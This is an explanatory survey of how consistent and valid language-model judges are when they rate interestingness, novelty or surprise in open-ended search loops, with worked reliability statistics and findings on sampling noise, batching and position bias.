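# How reliable are language models' ratings of what is interesting or novel?

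## Why search programs ask a model what is interesting, and what a reliable answer would be

An open-ended search program has no fixed goal. It generates new items, called candidates, keeps some of them, and uses those as parents for the next ones. Candidates may be training tasks for a robot, computer programs, images, texts, hypotheses or ideas for research papers. The kept candidates form an archive, and the program compares new candidates with the archive to check whether they are new. One round of producing, rating and keeping candidates is a generation, and the whole cycle is an open-ended loop. In many recent loops, a language model, called the judge, decides which candidates are worth keeping. The model or procedure that produces the candidates is called the generator, and one model can be both generator and judge.

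### Why newness is not enough

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of items it produces is novel and learnable. The observer predicts later items from the ones already seen. The sequence is novel if, for any fixed number of items seen, there is always a later item with a higher expected prediction error. It is learnable if the expected error in predicting any given item falls as the observer sees more of the sequence. A television showing random static isn't novel in this sense, because an observer who has learned the pattern of the static has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the sequence isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

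Hughes and colleagues include interest in the error measure rather than in either condition. They treat the interesting parts of an item as the features that the observer chooses to learn about. Somebody therefore has to choose those features, and a program that produces thousands of candidates cannot wait for a person to do so each time.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a search program doesn't select for what is interesting. The researchers trained an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. To 15 tasks worth learning they added 1,023 impossible ones and 90 numerical repeats, such as "collect N wood" for every N from 2 to 10. A common filter, learning progress, favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It screens out the impossible tasks, because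 their success rate stays at zero. But it doesn't screen out "collect 3 wood", because the agent does get better at that task with practice, and N can be increased indefinitely.

The older remedy is a hand-written formula for novelty, but trivial variations can satisfy it, and a search that optimises it tends to find them. Zhang and colleagues tried one that turned each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and counted a task as new if it fell outside the clusters of tasks already explored. This worked as well as a language model on numerical repeats, but did worse once they added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and then making a stone pickaxe. The embedding of a compound task can be far from those of its parts, even though an agent that can do both parts learns little by doing them in turn.

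### OMNI: a model that marks tasks as boring

OMNI keeps the learning-progress filter and adds a language model. At regular intervals the program measures the agent's success rate on every task. It computes learning progress as the gap between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of that rate, after a reweighting that magnifies changes on tasks the agent seldom completes. Then it sorts the task list:

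1. Take the unsorted task with the highest success rate and put it in the interesting set.
2. Show the model the interesting set, described as things the agent already does well, and ask which of the remaining tasks are boring in view of it.
3. Move those to the boring set, and repeat until every task has a label.

If "collect wood" is added to the set first, the model marks "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next pick may be "place table". The program multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights into probabilities, so a boring task is sampled a thousandth as often as an interesting one with equal learning progress. A mistake can also spread within a single pass, because a task wrongly kept in step 2 can enter the set that the model uses in the next round.

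Agents trained this way came close to agents trained with a hand-made oracle. However, the Crafter prompt contained three worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting. Because the prompt showed the model how to judge such repeats, its success on them is weak evidence of any general sense of interest.

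### OMNI-EPIC: a second judgement before training

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) dropped the fixed task list. Its generator, Claude 3 Opus, reads a few similar tasks from the archive, both solved and failed, and writes a new task in plain English. Another call turns the description into code for a simulated world. GPT-4o then receives the new task and the ten archived tasks with the closest embeddings, reasons in writing, and answers Yes or No to whether the new task is interesting. If the answer is No, the program discards the task and the generator tries again. If the answer is Yes, a simulated robot trains on the task, which enters the archive as a success or, after a limited number of revisions, as a failure.

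The generator is already instructed to produce interesting tasks. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for the second check. The generator is given only part of the archive, and evaluating a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one.

When OMNI wrongly labels a task boring, the task keeps a thousandth of its weight and is sorted again at the next evaluation. In OMNI-EPIC, by contrast, a wrong No removes the candidate permanently. If the model wrongly answers Yes, the candidate stays in the archive, where it can serve as a parent and later candidates can be compared with it. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) still uses this design, in a loop that invents task families for language models and admits a family only if a model rates it "interestingly new" compared with the three most similar ones in the archive.

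### Where an unreliable rating can enter

A rating in this kind of loop can become unreliable at four points: the call, the prompt, the candidate's origin and the archive excerpt.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a Yes on one call (a single request to the judge) and a No on another. Faldor and colleagues set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, which in principle makes the model choose the most likely word every time. Zhang and colleagues stored the judge's answers and reused them across runs. This saved money, but their repeated training runs did not fully repeat the judging, so one unlucky stored answer could affect many runs in the same way.

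Another OMNI experiment shows the effect of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms such as "gather wood" to the task list, and GPT-3 marked them as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". That is sensible for a reader of English, but this agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase from scratch. When the researchers added that fact to the prompt and kept the candidate tasks the same, GPT-3 reversed its judgments, and the agent learned 393 tasks instead of 307.

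It matters which model produced the output being judged if the judge overrates its own output (self-preference) or output from other models by the same developer (family preference). OMNI-EPIC pairs a generator from Anthropic with a judge from OpenAI, which rules out the simplest form of either bias. In a version of OMNI set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks as interesting and no second model checked them.

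OMNI-EPIC's archive can grow without limit, but the judge receives only ten entries from it, chosen by an embedding search. If the search misses the closest precedent, even a perfect judge may pass a duplicate. The compound tasks in OMNI suggest how that could happen, although the two projects used different embedding models.

### What "reliable" means

A judge can rate pointwise, scoring one candidate at a time, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) uses a pointwise prompt, in which the judge reads a theorem and returns a digit from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). OMNI-EPIC's judge also rates pointwise, but it chooses between only two ratings and is shown part of the archive.

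Reliability is the extent to which repeated ratings of the same candidate agree, whether or not they are right. Validity is the extent to which a rating tracks the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to model judges, linking low reliability to random error, which varies from call to call, and low validity to systematic bias, which shifts every rating in the same direction. Averaging several calls to the same judge reduces random error but not that judge's bias. Random error matters in a loop that keeps only the highest-rated candidates, because the top scorer among many tends to be worse than its score indicates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

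Some authors define reliability more broadly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, counts accuracy and robustness to bias as parts of it. The narrow sense is more useful here because a judge can be consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which evaluated 21 judges over about 541,000 judgements, found that two judges in commercial use had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also a position bias above 0.10, meaning that the order of the answers affected their judgements.

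### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose a judge scores four candidates from 0 to 9, three times each. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from stable differences between candidates. The scores within each row have a variance of 1, which is the noise. The four averages have a variance of 2.67. Of that 2.67, noise contributes 0.33, because each average combines three scores, and differences between candidates contribute the other 2.33. The intraclass correlation is 2.33 / (2.33 + 1), or 0.70. Averaging three calls cuts the noise variance to a third and raises the intraclass correlation to 0.88.

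*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a closely related measure and, following a convention from psychological testing, treats values above 0.7 as acceptable. This judge's coefficient is right at that threshold. If a search loop keeps every candidate that scores 7 or more, call 1 keeps A and C, call 2 keeps A and B, and call 3 keeps only A. The three archives differ despite the respectable coefficient because noise in the ratings moves candidates near the cutoff from one side to the other.

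Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The average squared gap between scores in the same row is 2. The average squared gap between all pairs of the twelve scores, whatever their row, is about 5.8, which is the disagreement to expect if the scores were assigned to candidates at random. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, here 0.66. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha also works with Yes/No labels and with missing ratings.

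Correcting for chance is essential when a filter rarely rejects anything. In one short OMNI-EPIC run, the judge rejected one task out of 23. Two judges that accepted tasks at random at that rate would still agree on about 92% of them. *Reliability without Validity* found that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell items apart by tens of percentage points, so it recommends chance-corrected agreement by default.

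Neither statistic can detect bias, and bias can even improve them. If candidate A deserves an average of 6 but gains two points on every call because it is long, correcting its scores to 6, 5 and 7 lowers the table's intraclass correlation from 0.70 to 0.40. The length bias had raised the correlation by adding a constant difference between candidates that was unrelated to merit.

Both figures also depend on how much the candidates differ. B and C have the same average, so if they are the only candidates, all the variation in the judge's scores is noise, even though the judge is no worse than before. A coefficient from a varied test set may therefore overstate the reliability of a judge that is normally used to tell a new task from its ten nearest neighbours.

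### Novel, creative, surprising, interesting

Novelty is difference from earlier work, while surprise depends on what an observer would have predicted. Creativity usually means newness together with some value. Interestingness is whether something deserves further attention, and it can differ from the other three. Gangloff gives two examples from mathematics. A dull generalisation of a theorem is new, but its proof is a routine adaptation. A reformulation may add no new fact and still be valuable because it shortens many proofs.

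Even within one field, "interesting" can mean many things. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) asks language models to rate the importance of eleven possible reasons why a mathematics problem might be interesting, including a surprising result, an elegant solution and ideas that are useful elsewhere. OMNI-EPIC's prompt combines several such reasons into a single yes-or-no judgment. A task passes if it is novel, creative, surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful, so two calls to the model can both return Yes for unrelated reasons.

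Most of the direct evidence on these questions concerns novelty, creativity or surprise, while the large audits of judges mostly concern the general quality of answers, so a figure for one quality is only indirect evidence about another. Few studies test interestingness by name, and even Gangloff explained "interesting" in the prompt as significant or central to working mathematicians. Two judges from different developers ranked theorems very similarly on that prompt, with a correlation of 0.895. Gangloff also compared theorems that mathematicians had singled out with dull variants written by a language model, which is a mathematical version of the "collect N wood" problem. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% expected by chance.

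## Tests that rate the same candidate again

The simplest check on a judge is to send it the same request several times and compare the answers. This requires no human ratings or agreed definition of interestingness, because it compares the judge only with itself. Few researchers have done this for novelty or surprise, so most of the figures below come from judges of summaries, chatbot answers, arithmetic or charts.

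### Surprise scored five times

Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, ran the test closest to an open-ended loop. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, each continued a single opening sentence for 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words). In some runs, the program inserted a new sentence every few hundred tokens to change the subject. A judge read passages of 96 tokens, each with the 600 tokens before it, and scored them from 0 to 10 for surprise, coherence, and connection (whether the passage sensibly joins distant parts of the earlier text). The judge scored each passage five times, and Ono Filho kept the median.

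Ono Filho measured the noise by having two Anthropic models score the same 89 passages five times each. The median spread of the five scores was 0.71 points for Claude Opus 5 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's scores varied much less, but it had scored almost every passage zero on connection. The chart of these results describes the rubric as being about what a passage adds to its nearest known equivalent. With the rubric for surprise, connection and coherence, Opus 5's spreads were about the same or slightly lower, at 0.45 to 0.70.

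A second check came about by accident, when two versions of the program that Ono Filho had already judged turned out to have written identical text. Across 79 passages, the two median scores matched exactly 91% of the time for surprise, 85% for connection and 71% for coherence. Agreement should be lower in a loop that calls the judge only once per candidate, because each median here combines five calls. Some of the agreement is also due to chance, since scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale, with surprise averaging 2.7 out of 10 in these runs.

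One passage scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. The judge inside the loop of Ono Filho's program had a cutoff of 5, so the passage would have passed on the first night and failed on the second. Ono Filho therefore compared average scores between conditions instead of counting passes.

Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then rated 140 passages with the same rubric. Its scores were about a point higher and much noisier, with spreads of 2.0 to 2.6, possibly in part because its reasoning mode was off. Its medians still correlated with those of Opus 5 at 0.85 for surprise, 0.77 for connection and 0.71 for coherence. Ono Filho had drawn equal numbers of those passages from seven conditions, some of them very dull, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get. In a random sample of 160 passages, which contained none of the inserted sentences, the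 correlations were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.65, respectively.

Three people also rated 63 passages for surprise and coherence, without knowing which version of the program had produced each one. Their average surprise ratings correlated with Opus 5's at 0.58, about as well as the people agreed with one another. The passages covered the range of Opus 5's surprise scores, which may have inflated the correlation. The people also found the uninterrupted text the most coherent. Opus 5 had not penalised the loss of fluency at each change of subject, and asking it to rate the passages a sixth time presumably would not have changed that.

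### A judge that gives everything the same score

A small spread is weak evidence of reliability, as Sonnet 5's zeros show. A judge could score 89 passages five times each and return zero on every call except one, when it returns a one. All five scores would agree on 88 of the 89 passages (99%), yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be exactly 0. This is because two scores for the same passage would be, on average, no closer than two scores picked at random from all 445. The average squared gap would be about 0.0045 in both cases.

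If the judge returned zero on all 445 calls, alpha would be undefined because the scores would not vary. A search loop using this judge would admit every candidate or none, depending on the cutoff. A useful report of repeatability therefore includes the range of the scores as well as their agreement.

### Agreement by task and model

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured repeatability with alpha. They ran three open-weight models as judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, it read two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie.

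| Judge | Alpha, summary consistency | Alpha, better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of these values reaches 0.8, which Haldar and Hockenmaier take as the threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the chatbot pairs. Using up to ten runs in early trials did not noticeably change the coefficients. This is expected, because alpha describes the noise in one run and extra runs only estimate it more precisely.

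In a third task, the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek model repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had low alpha for fluency, possibly because most of the summaries were fluent and there were few real differences to detect. Since the same judge can be reliable about one quality of a text but not another, a high alpha for factual consistency is little reason to trust a model's ratings of interest.

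Precise questions reduce the variation but don't remove it. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 geometry exams, which had right and wrong answers, four times each against 28 yes-or-no criteria. Two runs gave a student the same total out of 40 in 67.5% of comparisons, and the totals differed by more than a point in nearly a quarter.

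### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation between repeated scores usually comes from sampling, the random choice of words that the temperature setting controls. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, compared 11 judges at a temperature of 0.7 with the same judges at zero. The higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance in repeated scores, depending on the judge. Only one judge's scores became fully repeatable at zero.

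Setting the temperature to zero also hides how strongly a judge favors an answer. A judge that gives Yes a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will both answer Yes every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off sampling lowered agreement with human labels on the summary task by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Those losses are no larger than the variation between single runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. Taking the majority of three sampled runs gave a clearer improvement of 1.2 to 2.5 points over the average single run.

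The variation that remains at temperature zero comes partly from batching. A commercial server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different result. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model chooses, and so change the rest of the answer.

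Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether judges of arithmetic solutions give the same rankings when asked again. They set the pass marks before collecting data and planned to move on to a different study once the judges passed, but the judges never did. One judge ranked ten candidate solutions at temperature zero. When Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged the next day, it returned exactly the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 required.

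The same 100 requests were sent ten times over two days to test an initial suspicion that something had changed overnight. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% for two rounds on the same day and 80.0% for rounds on different days. A second test, over five days, gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The rankings therefore varied almost as much within a few hours as they did across days.

Requiring all ten candidates to keep the same rank is a strict standard. In the original 100 replays, the top candidate stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of pairwise orderings did not change. A loop that keeps only the best of ten would have chosen differently about once in 20 rounds, and one that uses the whole ranking would have been affected more than four times as often.

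Zhu and Zhang found that models from four providers gave identical rankings in 74% to 88% of same-day comparisons. They also ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Excluding malformed replies, 98.7% of rankings matched when the server was quiet, but only 89.3% matched when it was handling eight other streams of requests, an 8.4-fold rise in disagreement. Heavy load can evidently produce as much instability as they saw on commercial servers, but they could not establish that load was the cause there because customers cannot see how busy a provider's machines are.

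A provider may also change the system behind a model name without telling its users. It can point an undated name to a newer model. A dated name normally fixes the model's weights, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run the model. Some providers return a code, called a fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration. DeepSeek's code stayed constant, but only 87.9% of rankings matched. OpenAI's code had 19 different values in one day of tests, and rankings with the same code agreed no better than rankings with different codes.

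Zhu and Zhang saw no sign of such a change in the few days they sampled. The risk is greater for a loop that runs for months, because it may compare new candidates with archive entries that a different version of the judge admitted.

### Candidates that are almost tied

An earlier experiment by Zhu and Zhang shows that a judge can give nearly the same scores twice and still rank the candidates differently. The judge read part of a solution and estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. When they repeated the measurement in the same session, the estimates changed by a median of 0.007. But the new rankings of the four candidates in each task had a median correlation of 0.40 with the original rankings, below the required 0.90.

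The candidates were too close together for the judge to rank them. In the typical group, the two closest had estimates that differed by about 3 in 10 billion, far less than the noise. This was largely because of the task design, since in about 84% of tasks all four candidates were right or all four were wrong. A search loop could have the same problem if it keeps generating variants of a few successful candidates, because the variants may differ less than the judge's scores vary between calls.

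Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew a more optimistic conclusion in *Evolution without an Oracle*, from a judge used inside an evolutionary loop. Their program turns a request into a list of yes-or-no requirements, and GPT-4o checks each candidate against the list. The better half become parents, and the program uses the judge's written comments to revise them.

Zhao and colleagues had the judge rate the same charts repeatedly at a temperature of 0.8, and the intraclass correlation for a single rating was 0.895. In a separate test, they altered the charts slightly by rescaling them and adding visual noise, and this correlation was 0.933. Scores varied less for charts with higher average scores. They concluded that the judge is stable and reliable when it evaluates high-quality solutions, which would be reassuring for a loop that keeps only the best solutions.

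The evidence for that last step is weak. The correlation between a chart's average score and its variability was −0.566 for altered charts (p = 0.028) but −0.443 at high temperature (p = 0.098), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Those values imply a sample of only about 15 charts. A scale with a maximum also produces this pattern, because a chart that averages close to full marks has little room to vary. Two excellent charts can both get steady scores because they are near the maximum, and the judge may then be unable to tell which is better. Whether a chart has a title is also easier to judge than whether an idea is interesting, so these coefficients are probably higher than they would be for ratings of interest.

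### What averaging several calls gains

The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts how much reliability a judge gains from averaging. Let T be the variance that comes from stable differences between candidates, and N the variance of the noise in one score. The reliability of a single score is r = T / (T + N). If the errors in k calls are independent, averaging the calls leaves T unchanged and divides N by k. The reliability of the average is then T / (T + N/k), which simplifies to:

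R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide figures for a worked example. They asked language models to plan an asteroid-mining campaign, a problem from GTOC 12, the twelfth edition of an international competition in spacecraft trajectory design. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the plans against 26 true-or-false criteria. To check its consistency, del Campo and colleagues had it mark 20 plans five times each, and the reliability of a single marking was 0.748. For five markings the formula gives (5 × 0.748) / (1 + 4 × 0.748), which is 3.74 / 3.992, or 0.937. The coefficient that they observed for the average of five was also 0.937.

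The match only illustrates the Spearman–Brown formula. Both coefficients come from the same five runs, and under the standard definitions the second always equals the value the formula gives for the first. Testing the formula would require comparing the average of five runs with the average of five new ones. Ono Filho's accidental retest came close, although it compared medians.

The formula gives these values for judges with other starting points:

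| Reliability of one call | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.748 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few calls. A judge that starts at 0.30 needs seven calls to match one call to a judge at 0.748, so using a better judge or asking a clearer question may be more efficient than repeating calls.

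All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If a quarter of the noise variance in the GTOC 12 example were shared by all calls in a session, perhaps because they ran on the same version of the server software, the average of five calls would have a reliability of 0.88, not 0.94, when compared with another session. Making more calls in the same session could not raise it above 0.92. Spreading the calls over several days would help reduce this shared error.

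Averaging cannot separate candidates that the judge scores equally. Zhu and Zhang simulated their four-candidate rankings with up to 500 samples per measurement, which would have taken 748,000 calls, and none of the 500 simulated trials reached the required correlation. A third of the groups contained exact ties. For the ten-candidate rankings, combining five calls raised the share of identical rankings from about 80% to 98% in simulation. But that simulation assumed that each call returned the same underlying order with small random errors, so averaging was bound to recover that order.

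Del Campo and colleagues ran a consistency test, but in their main comparison they marked each plan only once. This was reasonable for their purpose because they averaged over about 100 plans per model, so the errors on individual plans largely cancelled. Averaging also makes benchmark scores more stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged evaluation moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ten repeated calls per item gave stable averages, although the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

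A search loop doesn't have this protection because it keeps or discards each candidate separately. The relevant figure for a search loop is therefore closer to the 21.2% than to the one point.

### What repetition cannot show

A model can give almost the same ratings every time and still be inaccurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, even though the human raters agreed closely with one another. Llama, the more consistent model, was also less accurate and scored answers 23 points too high on average.

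*LLM Judges as Raters* reports the same problem in essay marking, where "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The Spearman–Brown formula cannot detect this bias, because an error that recurs on every call for the same candidate counts as part of the true score, T.

Ono Filho found an error of this kind in the surprise and connection scores. The program rotated through four inserted sentences, and the base models began to repeat what they had written the last time the same sentence appeared. When the program inserted a sentence every 150 to 300 tokens, between 65% and 80% of the passages after an insertion were mostly word-for-word repeats. The original was often outside the 600 tokens shown to the judge, so the judge rated the copy as surprising and, above all, as well connected. Rating each passage five times did not expose the error, because the judge saw the same 600 tokens each time.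 With the copied passages removed, the gain in connection from inserting a sentence every 150 tokens fell from 2.37 points to 0.71, while the gain in surprise fell only from 1.42 to 1.19.

Repeating a request also repeats its arbitrary details, so it can't show how much they affect the rating. In Zhu and Zhang's first version of the probability test, the judge answered A or B, and one letter stood for "correct". When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the ranking of the candidates tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63 between the two versions. The wording of the question can matter as much. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), plausible edits to the prompt changed the accuracy of novelty judges by more than 50 percentage points.

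## Tests that change the order or length of what is rated

The swap test measures how much a judge's choice between two candidates depends on the order in which it reads them. The researcher shows the judge A and then B, asks which is better, and asks again in a separate call with B first. If the judge chooses the same candidate both times, the order did not change its verdict. If it chooses the same slot both times, whether first or second, the verdict changed with the order, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a position flip.

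### Counting the flips

Suppose a judge sees N pairs in both orders and may not declare a tie. Let F be the number of pairs on which it chooses the first slot twice, and S the number on which it chooses the second slot twice. Then:

share of inconsistent pairs = (F + S) / N

lean towards the first slot = (F − S) / N

Here are two invented judges, each with 100 pairs:

| Judge | Same candidate twice | First slot twice (F) | Second slot twice (S) |
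|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 28 | 2 |
| Y | 70 | 15 | 15 |

Both judges are inconsistent on 30% of pairs, but only Judge X is systematically biased, with a lean of 0.26. Judge Y has a lean of zero, and its counts are what one would expect if it judged 40 pairs on their merits and chose at random in both orders for the other 60. Half of those 60 verdicts would stay the same after the swap by chance, so a consistent verdict doesn't prove that the judge had a real preference.

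When the order is swapped, some verdicts flip only because of random error between calls. To isolate the effect of position, a researcher has to compare the flip rate with the rate at which verdicts change when the order stays the same.

*BayesJudge* (2026) counts how often models that judge summaries gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two summaries was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one, so most of its inconsistency was a bias towards the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 comparisons, which looks more like indecision because 68 favoured the second position, 38 favoured the first and 36 fitted neither pattern.

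### Hypotheses, names and cities

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose the better of two research hypotheses, showing each pair in both orders. One hypothesis came from a published paper. A language model had written the other from the same research question, but with the wrong source ideas or only some of the right ones. The judges were mostly models from 2024, so the figures are dated. Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory answers in the two orders on 92% of pairs, GPT-4o on 62%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent, on 19%.

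A judge that always chooses the hypothesis in the same position gets exactly half of these verdicts right, which probably explains why many of the models scored close to 50%. Models that contradicted themselves less often were not always better judges. Llama 3.1 70B contradicted itself on 39% of pairs, less often than GPT-4o, but it chose the wrong hypothesis both times on another 53%.

Choices with no right answer are closer to judgements of interest. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two baby names, two fictional cities or two numbers. Each model saw 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and under 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, which means that swapping the names changed its choice in at least 64% of comparisons. The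 other four models chose the first name 51% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 Mini chose the first city only 39% of the time.

Haiku 4.5 therefore strongly favoured the first slot when given names and the second when given summaries. A developer can't measure a judge's position bias on one kind of material and use the result to correct its ratings of every other kind.

### Newer judges and closer candidates

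Recent models do better on research proposals, though results vary by model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected more than 6,000 comparisons of model-written proposals from 105 computer scientists and had language models judge the same material. For 11 of these models, they then swapped the order of the proposals in 500 comparisons. On overall quality, Qwen3-Max kept its verdict 92.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 86.6% and GPT-4o only 45.0%. Although GPT-4o changed more than half of its verdicts, it agreed with the experts about equally often in the two orders (62.6% and 60.9%), so its accuracy score alone would hardly have revealed the inconsistency.

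Flips are more common when the candidates are close in quality. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro compared proposals by four models in 1,200 pairs. It reversed itself or declared a tie in at least one order on 250 pairs, and a second judge did so on 220. Gemini's judgments were unstable in this way on 72 of the 200 pairs that matched the top two models, but on only 16 of the 200 that matched the top-ranked model with the bottom-ranked one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small. Candidates bred from the same parents are likely to be close in quality.

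In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each, typically changing 2% of the text. The judge had to choose the sounder plan in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single verdicts, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. The difference between those figures is half the share of pairs on which its answer changed with the order, so that share was about 46%. The same calculation gives between 14% and 20% for the strongest models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

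These rates are higher than a random sample of such pairs would give, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models solved in both orders. They also concern soundness, not interest. Still, Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias on ordinary chatbot answers in *Reliability without Validity*, where the share of times it chose the first answer was within 0.004 of one half. Low position bias on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how a judge will treat near-duplicates.

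When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original plan first. A habit of picking the first plan doesn't fully explain this, because when Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Yet it accepted the flawed plan when it read that plan first. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how the judge then assesses the original.

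### Lists longer than two

The equivalent test for a judge that reads a whole list at once, as OMNI's does, is to shuffle the list. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) did this with models that rank recommendations. The order of the input changed both the final rankings and the preferences between individual items. Reducing the average advantage of particular positions was not enough to make the rankings consistent, because a judge can favour no position on average and still produce a different ranking after each shuffle.

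Scoring candidates one at a time does not remove every effect of order, because the prompt still lists the scoring criteria in some sequence. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from one fixed sequence with rankings balanced over several. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top candidate changed in 21% to 38% of cases. A loop that keeps only the top candidate from each batch would keep a different one in those cases.

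### What it costs to correct for order

One remedy is to count only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped. This doubles the number of calls and turns every reversed verdict into a tie. The ties did little harm in Wang and colleagues' study because it ranked four models by their results over hundreds of pairs. Scoring all 250 unstable pairs as ties left the ranking unchanged. Even when the researchers assigned those pairs in the way most damaging to the ranking, the top two models stayed above the bottom two.

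When a pair is tied, a search loop can keep both candidates, which fills the archive with near-duplicates, or always keep the older one, which puts new candidates at a disadvantage. With GPT-4o as the judge in *Ideation Arena*, it would face this choice on more than half of the pairs.

Judging every pair in both orders also takes many more calls than scoring each candidate alone. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so it takes 90 calls instead of ten. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* called its novelty judge three times in each order, which would bring the total to 270. *PsychePass* (2026) needs fewer calls because it uses a four-round tournament that matches contestants with similar records. For ten contestants, that is 20 pairs, or 40 calls with swapping. But in its pilot tests on therapy dialogues, swapping alone did not remove the position bias, so it cut each pair of dialogues into stages and alternated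 them: A's first stage, B's first, B's second, then A's second.

The other common remedy is to average the results from the two orders. *Before the Action* (2026), which compares sets of hypotheses, converts five possible verdicts, from "significantly better" to its opposite, into scores between 1 and 0, then averages the scores from both orders. This cancels the judge's lean toward one position and keeps more information than discarding every verdict that flips when the order is reversed. But *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averaged judge is still less sensitive to quality than the same judge would be without its lean.

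If a judge chooses the first of two equally good candidates with probability p, then averaging the two orders leaves a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the judge's underlying sensitivity near equal quality. Sensitivity here means how fast the log-odds of choosing a candidate rise with its advantage in quality. Liu and colleagues write the fraction as 1 − D², where D = 2p − 1 is the net preference for the first slot. The fraction is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.36 when p is 0.9.

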